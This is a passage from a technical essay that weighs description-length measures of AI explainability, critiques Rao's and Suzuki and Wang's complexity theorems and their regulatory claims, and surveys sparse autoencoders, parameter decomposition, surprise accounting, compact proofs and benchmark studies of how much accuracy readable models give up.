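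This undermines any attempt to measure how many extra bits accuracy requires across all possible programs, because that number is a difference between two complexities. Suppose the shortest known descriptions of a rule list and a more accurate network take 1,000 and 5,000 bits. The gain in accuracy seems to require 4,000 extra bits. But if the shortest descriptions that exist take 900 and 600 bits, the network is 300 bits simpler. An upper bound on the difference would need a lower bound on the rule list's complexity. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (2020) proves a similar result for a measure of how different two objects are, which is also built from complexities. No program can produce estimates that converge to this measure from above or from below.

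Each way around the problem has a limitation. Vitányi mentions a fast method that produces a fairly short list of programs, one of which is guaranteed to be nearly as short as possible, but the method doesn't identify which one. He also cites work by Bloem and colleagues on data from a restricted class of sources. For such data, a program can estimate complexity so that the probability of an error of more than k bits falls exponentially with k, but they did not work this out for concrete classes.

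The simplest solution is to restrict the language. Every rule list in the bank's code finishes in a few steps, so a search can in principle try all of them up to a given length and prove that no shorter one is as accurate. Bartlett and colleagues did this for formulas of up to ten nodes. A shadow price can therefore be exact within a fixed code, although it may differ under another code.

### Rao's two functions and the complexity gap

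Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to study explanations in general. The black box is a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is another function g with the same kinds of input and output. Rao counts g as interpretable if its complexity K(g) is at most some threshold k. Two functions then describe the trade-off:

- ε(k) is the smallest error of any explanation of at most k bits.
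- κ(δ) is the fewest bits of any explanation with an error of at most δ.

The functions ε(k) and κ(δ) describe the same curve, since ε(k) is at most δ exactly when k is at least κ(δ). Unlike the bank's trade-off curve, this curve measures error against the black box's answers instead of real outcomes, so it is about faithfulness, and it allows any program as an explanation. Vereshchagin and Vitányi had already studied the same pair of functions for strings of data, and a list of a model's answers is such a string.

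Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation noticeably simpler than the black box must differ from it on at least one input. This follows because if the explanation g gave the same answer as the black box f on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not be more complex than g.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit how rare the differences between a model and its explanation can be. Suppose a network agrees with a short rule list except on 100 possible borrowers, scattered at random among the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes/no features. Identifying those exceptions takes about 1,475 bits. An explanation that omits them is shorter by that amount and still matches the network on about 99.99% of possible borrowers.

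Rao uses the gap theorem to derive a lower bound on error, but only on the worst-case error, the largest difference on any single input. For yes/no answers, one mistake among a million inputs gives the same worst-case error as a mistake on every input. If the outputs can be any number, the bound is zero, because two different numbers can be arbitrarily close.

### Where the stronger theorems fail

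A more ambitious result in the paper concerns a black box that gives random yes/no answers. Its inputs have n yes/no features, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Rao states that every explanation is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of them until its length comes close to 2ⁿ bits.

For the bank's 20 features, that would be nearly 1,048,576 bits. But on the exact curve for random functions, an error rate of 25% requires only about 0.19 × 2ⁿ bits, or 198,000 for 20 features.

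Rao's proof first shows, correctly, that the chance of one fixed explanation agreeing with a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs is at most about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ). It then applies a union bound, multiplying this by the number of explanations of at most k bits, which is less than 2^(k+1), to bound the chance that any of them succeeds. This is useful only while k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ, but Rao applies it with k close to 2ⁿ and asserts that the probability is small enough to offset the number of explanations. For 20 features, the resulting bound is about 2^859,000, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed one.

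The corrected figure, 198,000 bits, is about a fifth of Rao's but still far too much for a person to follow, so Rao is right that random functions have no short and accurate explanation. The result is of limited use for trained models, though, because a model with random answers could not predict anything.

Other results are about smooth functions. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Rao shows that an explanation can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into small cells and storing one value for each. If every input variable lies between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, this takes 64 cells for two input variables and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

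That many cells are always enough, but many functions need far fewer. Rao also gives a lower bound to show that the growth is unavoidable, but the bound is false as stated. It is that, for any L-Lipschitz function of d inputs, an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least a constant times L × 2^(−k/d). A function that always outputs zero is a counterexample, because it is L-Lipschitz for every L and a program of a few bits reproduces it without error. The proof wrongly treats L as a lower limit on how much the function varies, when it is an upper limit. It also assumes that a short program can output only a limited number of different values, which is false for a program that simply returns its first input.

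Even if the lower bound were true, it wouldn't show exponential growth, because solving it for k gives roughly d × log₂(L/δ), or about 33 bits for the ten-input example, ignoring constants. A different argument establishes exponential growth for the hardest smooth functions. Divide the input space into cells and give the function a small upward or downward bump in each one. An explanation with an error smaller than the height of the bumps determines the direction of every bump, so most of these functions need about one bit per cell. Not every function of many inputs is hard to explain, though. A linear credit score with 1,000 features takes about 6,600 bits at the bank's precision.

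Rao also argues that local explanations, which cover only inputs near a particular case, are much shorter, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the neighborhood's radius. This is true if the function barely changes within the neighborhood, because one stored value is enough. For larger neighborhoods, the proof again uses many cells but leaves out the bits needed to store their values. If the proof were right, we could widen the neighborhood to cover all inputs and get a very short explanation of any smooth function.

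Finally, Rao states a law of diminishing returns for smooth functions: beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. This is trivially true, because once an explanation is allowed as many bits as the black box's own shortest program, the error is zero and more bits can't reduce it. The theorem gives no information about shorter explanations, which are the only useful ones. Rao uses it to support choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error, arguing that further bits bring ever smaller improvements. But Vereshchagin and Vitányi's proof that almost every shape of curve occurs rules out such a law in general.

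### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang also take into account how well the system performs. For an input x, their AI system gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x). Let E be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system behaves on x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. They prove that

log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c,

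where c is a constant that is the same for every system, input and output. The first term is the system's log loss on that output. Averaged over real inputs and outputs, the inequality puts a lower limit on log loss plus explanation length.

The proof builds a program that produces y from x:

1. A fixed interpretation program reads the explanation and calculates the system's probabilities for x.
2. The probabilities define a code in which y takes log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits, plus at most 4.
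3. The interpretation program, the explanation and the code word together produce y, so their total length is at least C(y|x).

The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c includes the length of the interpretation program. In effect, this is a two-part code with the explanation as the model.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Whether they conflict depends on why the environment is complex. The table applies the inequality to three tasks with million-bit outputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms:

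| Task | Complexity of output given input | Best possible log loss | Explanation needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a million coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Multiply two 500,000-bit numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recite one fixed random string | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The coin tosses are as complex as any output of that length, but the best system gives heads and tails equal probability, and one sentence explains it completely. The four conditions (a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and a faithful one) therefore conflict only if "good performance" means a low log loss, rather than one close to the best attainable.

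Multiplication is a structured task with long outputs, but a short program produces them, so a perfect system can have a short explanation. Only the recital requires a long explanation. Suzuki and Wang use an example like the recital to show that their bound can exceed the one based on entropy, the best possible average log loss. They acknowledge that the inequality gives no useful bound if entropy replaces complexity.

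The notebook shows that the average complexity of a source's outputs exceeds their entropy by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program for the source's probabilities. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than a description of the source. It can require a long explanation when that description is long and the system has learned most of it.

The inequality also sets only a weak minimum on explanation length when outputs are short. A program can always print y directly, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For the bank's yes/no decisions, the inequality gives no useful minimum for explaining a single decision, however large the network. For a chatbot's 500-word answer, the minimum is at most about 22,000 bits, the length of the answer. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the explanation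 for any one input, but this can raise the minimum only to about the length of the longest output.

We get a stronger limit by treating many questions as one long input and all their answers as one long output. Suppose a system gives the phone numbers of a million people, and each number is seven random digits. One number takes about 23 bits, so a single answer requires almost no explanation. All the answers together take about 23 million bits, and a completely faithful explanation of a perfect system must be about that long.

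"It looks up the name in the phone book" is a clear explanation of this system, but it isn't completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense because the numbers can't be calculated from it. It would be completely faithful if the interpretation program already contained the phone book. The 23 million bits would then be part of the constant c, and the inequality would no longer require a long explanation. As with the bank's composite feature, the length of the explanation depends on what the reader already has.

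The inequality applies to readable models and surrogates as well as to black boxes. A short text that completely describes a model is a completely faithful explanation of it, so the model must have a high log loss if the outputs are complex in the way the recital is. A surrogate that only approximates the black box can't avoid this, because its own predictions are subject to the same limit. The limit doesn't apply to explanations that don't predict outputs, such as a list of the features a network uses.

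For language models, the argument also needs the premise that human text has a great deal of structure that no short program can capture. Suzuki and Wang call this a hypothesis, based on the poor results of text generation before large models, and expect further evidence as AI develops. The evidence is reasonable, but Chaitin's theorem prevents a proof. To show that the inequality requires a very long explanation for a precisely defined task, we would have to prove that the task's source has high complexity, and such proofs are impossible for complexity beyond the constant L.

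### What follows for regulation

Both papers draw conclusions for law, and both use length as a stand-in for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, which is enough for an impossibility proof. They calculate that someone reading English without a break would read about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights takes 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight, so reading it would take at least seven years. This rules out the full list of weights as an explanation that a person reads from beginning to end, but not a long explanation that people consult in parts, like a phone book.

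Rao makes the stronger assumption that every function below a certain complexity is interpretable. AlphaZero would then count as interpretable, because its training program is short. Rao also relies on the invariance theorem to treat complexity as independent of the description language, since the constant that bounds the difference between two languages becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But explanations that people can read are short, so the constant may be larger than the threshold meant to represent human capacity.

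Rao's main legal conclusion, a "trilemma", is that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error. The proof relies on the lower bound for worst-case error, which Rao says exceeds any negligible level once a model is complex enough. But the bound is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, and it doesn't grow with the model's complexity. For the network with 100 exceptional borrowers, the rule list's average error is about 0.01%, which a regulator might well accept. The gap theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that an explanation simpler than the model cannot match it on every input.

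Rao's reading of specific regulations has the same problem. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rao suggests this requirement may conflict with the demand for accuracy, because a much simpler explanation must have substantial error. The theorems don't show that the error is substantial, and a user can interpret an output without a complete copy of the system. Rao also argues that explanations of credit models under SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, would grow exponentially with the number of inputs. That claim relies on the Lipschitz results, and the linear credit score with 1,000 features is a counterexample.

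Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This is sensible for a general-purpose language model, if their hypothesis about text is right. But "always" goes too far, because the arrest rules are a complete explanation of themselves, and the inequality doesn't exclude short explanations for systems that make simple decisions. Suzuki and Wang also leave open how to measure partial faithfulness, so a regulator can't use their theorem to decide how much faithfulness to demand.

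Some of Rao's recommendations are reasonable even without the theorems. Rao says regulators should state how long an explanation may be and how much error it may have, set stricter limits for riskier uses, and ask only for explanations of the behavior relevant to a given purpose. Rao also proposes checking whether a requirement is feasible before imposing it. If any program counts as an explanation, such a check can generally prove only that the requirement can be met, by finding an explanation that is short and accurate enough. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If the regulator instead asks for a rule list of at most 200 bits in a stated code, an exhaustive search could in principle determine whether the requirement can be met.

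## Measuring an explanation of a network in bits

We can know limits on the length of explanations without knowing how to find one or how long the existing ones are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations by tracing how a network's weights and internal signals produce its output. Some now score their explanations by description length, though they disagree about what an explanation should describe.

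### Encoding the internal signals

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each layer produces 768 of them per token. Reading them one by one explains little, because a single activation usually helps to represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. Its encoder turns them into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder approximately reconstructs the activations by adding up the active features. Each feature stands for a fixed pattern of activations, and the set of these patterns is called the dictionary. People label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

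Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code for activations. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the active features for each token. If L₀ of the D features are active and each value takes B bits, a token takes at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D) bits,

because the receiver needs to know which features are active as well as their values. The error is either the difference between the original and reconstructed activations or the rise in the network's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original. They set a tolerance for the error and choose the autoencoder with the shortest description that meets it.

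Researchers more often judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction error and its number of active features. That standard favors ever wider dictionaries, up to one with a separate entry for every set of activations. Only one feature is then active at a time, but the dictionary is just a list of examples. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the extremes for GPT-2, with 7 bits per value:

| Code for the activations | Values sent per token | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
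|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| Typical autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but that figure comes from multiplying two terms that their formula adds. The comparison also favors the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

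The formula alone doesn't rule out extreme dictionaries. Suppose a dataset has a billion tokens and the dictionary has one entry for each. Encoding a token then takes only 37 bits, including 30 to point to its entry, which is far fewer than with the autoencoder. This figure, like those in the table, leaves out the decoder, whose share per token normally becomes negligible as the data grow. But this dictionary grows with the data, so its entries add another 5,376 bits per token, compared with about 0.13 for the 25,000-entry decoder.

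Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the score on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error, 0.0150, and rounded each nonzero value to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. An autoencoder of moderate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The features of wider and sparser autoencoders looked like whole digits, and those of narrower ones looked like small fragments. To support the claim that the strokes are the most meaningful features, they showed sample pictures but did not test the claim with readers.

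Minimizing description length also discourages some feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. We could replace them with three features that mean "only the first", "only the second" and "both". This split is better by a count of active features, since the average per token falls from 0.20 to 0.19. But it is worse by description length, since stating which features are active takes 0.954 bits per token instead of 0.938. If the original two features were active together on 8% of tokens, the three features would take only 0.685 bits, and the split would shorten the description.

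*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a fuller count that includes the remaining error and each token's share of the dictionary. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that activate features in blocks, using activations from DINOv3, an image network from Meta. The largest part of the description identifies which features are active, and blocks shorten that part. Naming four of 25,000 features separately takes 58 bits, while naming one of 6,250 blocks of four takes 13 bits. Descriptions that used blocks were shorter at every dictionary width and sparsity level, and blocks of two to four features gave the shortest ones.

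Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately, which isn't measured in bits. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 312 million possible pairs, too many for anyone to check for interactions. Even if the features meet this requirement, they describe only what a layer represents, not how the network calculates it.

### Encoding the weights in use

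*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to the weights instead. It defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description, per input, of the network's behavior. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a small but complete language model with 67 million weights. Their method has three parts:

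1. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each one detects a single pattern in its input and adds a single pattern to its output.
2. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs for each token.
3. Training reduces the number of needed subcomponents. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same after the removal of any combination of the others, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage.

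The last requirement rules out descriptions with a separate component for every input, each designed to produce the right output. Such a description would need only one component per input, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the original network. Its components would fail the removal test because they would interfere with one another if several were present at once.

The method produced about 10,000 working subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 per token. One subcomponent responds to the word "it" and interacts with another that responds to verbs such as "is", so that together they detect phrases like "it is". In further runs, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the method doesn't split features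 into more subcomponents just because more are available.

The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats per token. With only the needed subcomponents, the loss rises to 2.94 nats, an increase of about a third of a bit per token. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the explanation leaves out much of what the model learned later.

The removal test also had a mixed result. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, the adversary could shift the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, enough to ruin the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good explanation has to survive every such attack, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused parts. But they don't know how much robustness is enough.

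These counts give a rough length in bits. For a reader who already has the 10,000 subcomponents, naming 205 of them takes about 2,700 bits per token. A reader without them also needs their contents, which are 315,000 to 787,000 numbers, depending on the matrices they come from. At eight bits per number, that is 2.5 to 6.3 million bits. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for both readers when they group subcomponents into larger components. Their score for a grouping adds the bits needed to name each active group to a penalty for the group's size. A parameter α, which they did not tune carefully, sets the balance between the two.

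They also regard a short description of the weights in use as only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Listing 205 subcomponents doesn't explain how those subcomponents combine, especially at the nonlinear steps between matrices, and a few weights can take part in a complicated calculation.

Some single subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. To separate such jobs, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that rises slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. They justify this by arguing that a frequently used subcomponent needs more bits of precision, just as a fitted number does when there are more data. They consider it an open problem to find a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

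### Adding the reader's share

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* defines the compositional description length of an explanation as the sum of its structural cost and its interpretation cost. The structural cost is the number of bits needed to describe each part of the network and the connections between the parts. The interpretation cost is the length of the method that translates the parts into human terms.

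The main theorem is that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than this sum. The wiring and the parts are enough to rebuild the model, and applying the translation method to the model produces the explanation. The wiring, the parts and the method together are therefore a description of the explanation, so the shortest description can't be longer than they are.

The framework also requires that someone could rebuild each part from its explanation to within a set error. Without this requirement, an explanation could stay under the upper limit by calling every part "a mathematical function", which is very short but uninformative. Lowering the sum doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation, because the explanation may already have been much shorter than the limit.

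The demonstration is a calculation for a simple linear model that uses 64 inputs to identify two animals and two colors. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. Describing the model as a single block takes 2,096 bits. If the animal and color outputs share an intermediate part, the description takes 1,824 bits. Removing an unnecessary connection from the shared part to the color output saves 64 bits of weights and 16 bits of wiring, which brings the description down to 1,744 bits. The animal and color paths are then separate, so a person can study each one alone.

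The calculation counts only the bits needed to describe the structure. The paper argues that separating the paths doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, but in other cases a shorter decomposition might use less familiar parts. Such a decomposition is an improvement only if it saves more structural bits than it adds in interpretation. According to the paper, researchers have mostly worked on reducing the number of structural bits, which is easier to calculate.

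The number of bits needed to describe the structure would be enough by itself if the code always gave more interpretable decompositions shorter descriptions. The paper proves this, but the proof assumes that shorter descriptions are easier to understand, which would have to be tested on people.

### Counting coincidences

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), measures an explanation of a behavior by adding two quantities, both in bits. The first is how surprising the behavior still is given the explanation, and the second is how much the explanation relies on coincidence.

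ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each explanation in the table adds a pattern to the one above it:

| Pattern pointed out | Bits for the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
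|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely, so each output has one bit of surprise. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing the gate lowers the surprise of each TRUE output to 0.415 bits.

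The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching positions, at one bit per pair. This pattern makes the two halves tend to differ and raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The last pattern covers seven pairs of gates. Together, the patterns make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so one half is always TRUE, and so is the OR of the two.

Describing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes only 15.08 bits of surprise, so on its own it saves almost nothing. The next seven bits remove 91 bits of surprise. A search that added one pattern at a time and stopped when the gains became small would miss the full explanation, just as an analyst could stop too early on a trade-off curve with a sudden drop.

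The total resembles a two-part code, and ARC compares it to the BIC. But the shortest two-part code for the 256 outputs would use the model "always TRUE", which takes very few bits and makes no errors. That model describes the outputs without explaining why this circuit produces them. In surprise accounting, the reader already has the whole circuit, and an explanation has to derive the behavior from patterns in it. The bits measure how much of the behavior still looks like a coincidence, not how much information is missing, because the circuit already determines every output.

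ARC can also judge when to stop looking for a better explanation. It built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its opposite, so it knows that it put in no other pattern on purpose. For other systems, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A network that has memorized unrelated facts may have no explanation shorter than a lookup table, in which case ARC would accept the table.

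### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

An explanation can also reduce the work needed to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each of their proofs is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a particular network, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

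The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. To find shorter ones, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. They found that a network pays much more attention to larger numbers, copies the number it attends to, and almost ignores the order. With this structure, correct answers on inputs with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on the rest. Even shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Averaged over the 151 networks, the results were:

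| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of some terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. Raising the guarantee from 70.2% to 95.3% takes about 1.3 million operations per percentage point, and raising it from 95.3% to 99.92% takes about 30 trillion per point. The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, but the better one uses the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with one of the inputs.

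A proof's length is counted in operations rather than bits of description, and a proof with 2 million steps is too long for a person to read. But the length shows how much checking an explanation makes unnecessary, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the test to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. A proof based on their explanation ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed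 at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The program that calculates the guarantee has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

An accurate description doesn't always shorten the proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes an earlier account of networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock. That account described one layer by listing what it does for every input. Such a list is no shorter than the behavior it describes and gives little insight into how the layer works.

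Small errors are the main obstacle to proofs for larger networks. In the transformers that pick the largest number, the product of four matrices determines the attention. One simple pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less calculation, but the proof would then have to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless.

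ARC concludes that proofs are too strict for large networks. It prefers estimates that treat errors as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC's estimates for the same kind of transformer came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they aren't guarantees.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores how to build proofs without working out each one by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one set of features for many layers, and derives a limit on the model's loss from the features. Part of the error in this limit comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the neuron's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. This part of the error measures how far the features fall short of the requirement that readers can understand them separately.

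The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the neuron's total feature strength. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In the layer examined most closely, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the crosscoder's performance without the penalty and 63% with a moderate penalty. The method can give useful guarantees for single layers, but the errors across the whole model are still too large.

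## How much accuracy readable models give up in practice

Instead of explaining a black box, we can replace it with a readable model, but that model may predict less well. Few studies measure this loss in bits. Most report it in percentage points of accuracy, and others in squared error or scores with no natural unit, so we can't compare their results directly.

### Why the trade-off is disputed

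A well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows predictive performance falling as explainability rises. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must fall this way, and argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offenses.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains that both patterns can occur. It leaves readability undefined, assuming only that someone has sorted the available models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data, and that a learning program picks the model with the fewest errors on those data. The chosen model's error then has two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model the program could have chosen. Estimation error is the extra error from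 picking a worse model because the sample was limited.

Allowing only readable models can't reduce the approximation error, because the best readable model was already available. It can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer models that fit the sample by luck. Suppose the bank's learning program has these error rates:

| Models allowed | Best possible error | Actual error with 500 loans | Actual error with 50,000 loans |
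|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10% | 17% | 10.7% |
| Readable models only | 12% | 14% | 12.2% |

Restricting the choice to readable models improves accuracy by 3 percentage points with 500 loans but lowers it by 1.5 points with 50,000. These figures assume that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of loans, as in the standard bound. If some black-box model makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to the number of loans, and the advantage of readable models disappears with fewer loans.

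Requiring a readable model can also make a good one take much longer to find, even when it doesn't lower the best possible accuracy. Suppose the bank wants a rule with three alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and D, or E and F". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast program can always find a good rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. A fast program can find an accurate rule in a larger language, where the rule is a list of conditions of the form "u or v or w" that must all hold. But with 20 yes/no features there are 64,000 such conditions to choose from, and the finished rule may use too many for anyone to follow. Learning a rule in the larger language also takes more data.

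### Gaps across many datasets

One study compared readable and black-box models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of tabular data. Readable models were limited to seven elements, meaning seven nodes in a tree, seven rules or seven coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and nonlinear support vector machines, plus any tree, rule set or linear model with more than 50 elements. Models were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

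The best black box outscored the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets. Most of the gaps were small, but a few were very large, and on a few datasets the readable model was far better. The black boxes' advantage was larger when no straight boundary separated the two classes well and smaller when the data contained more noise. The comparison slightly favors the black boxes because it included more kinds of them, and the best model on each side was the one with the best score on the test data.

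Part of the gap came from how the readable models were trained. Small models trained to imitate the best black box predicted the real outcomes slightly better, on average, than equally small models trained on the outcomes themselves. This may be because the black box had already filtered out some of the noise.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to compare readable methods with one another. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the top-ranked method was explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features. Symbolic regression was close behind, and the two methods' predictive scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Ordinary linear models were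 among the weakest. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and a simple method called naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods had no clear order.

Billa and colleagues' results show that the accuracy given up for readability depends on which readable method is used. A study that compared neural networks only with linear models would overstate the loss for many numerical problems. Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their results can't show how large the loss is.

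The methods Billa and colleagues call readable also differ greatly in description length. An explainable boosting machine with a 30-step curve for each of the bank's 20 features would store 600 numbers. At 6.64 bits each, they would take about 4,000 bits, compared with 67.5 for the whole rule list. Billa and colleagues don't compare readability across types of model because they know of no objective way to do it. Within a type, they measure it by counting coefficients or nodes. For example, the lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero, used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression and predicted about as well.

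Symbolic regression did worse relative to the other methods on datasets with more cases. More computing time didn't help, and the formulas stayed very small however much data there was. Billa and colleagues suspect that the program's rule for choosing a formula penalizes complexity too heavily. A two-part code would allow longer formulas as the data accumulate, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to the selection rule rather than to limits on what formulas can express.

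The "interpretability tax" here is measured in training time. A method that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees than the usual step-by-step method, and took about 100 times as long.

### Models built in readable steps

A count of coefficients or nodes ignores the order in which a reader takes in a model. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat a model as the end of a path of small steps. One step might change a single coefficient in a linear model or add a single question to a tree. They score a path of K steps by

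γc(m₁) + γ²c(m₂) + … + γᴷc(m_K),

where c(m_k) is the prediction error of the model after k steps and γ determines how much the later steps count. A lower score means a more readable path, and a model gets the score of its best path.

In one example, a formula estimates a child's age by adding 2.12 times height and subtracting 0.94 times weight, both in standardized units. Its squared error is 0.25. The error after one step is 1.13 if a reader learns the height term first and 4.74 if the reader learns the weight term first. The second error is worse than the 2.04 for having no model, because the weight term alone implies that heavier children are younger. At γ = 1, the path that starts with height scores 1.38 and the other scores 4.99. Description length is the same for both paths because they end at the same formula.

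Another path takes the most accurate step available each time. Its errors are 0.42 and then 0.39, so it scores 0.81 at γ = 1. That makes it more readable than the path to the better formula, although it ends at a less accurate model. At γ = 10, it scores 43.2 and the path to the better formula scores 36.3, so the order reverses. The data don't determine γ, so an analyst has to decide how much a reader benefits from accurate early steps.

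Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of interpretability as the trade-off curve between a model's path score and its final error. Both are measured in squared error, so the price is not in bits. The final error is also the last term in the path score, so if two models take the same number of steps and have equal errors at every step before the last, the one with the lower final error counts as more readable.

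They apply the method to average test scores in California schools. The starting model uses only the share of students who qualify for subsidized lunches. Four steps extend it, with all variables standardized:

| Step | Change | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Subsidized lunches, −0.87 | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add district income, 0.23 | 0.122 |
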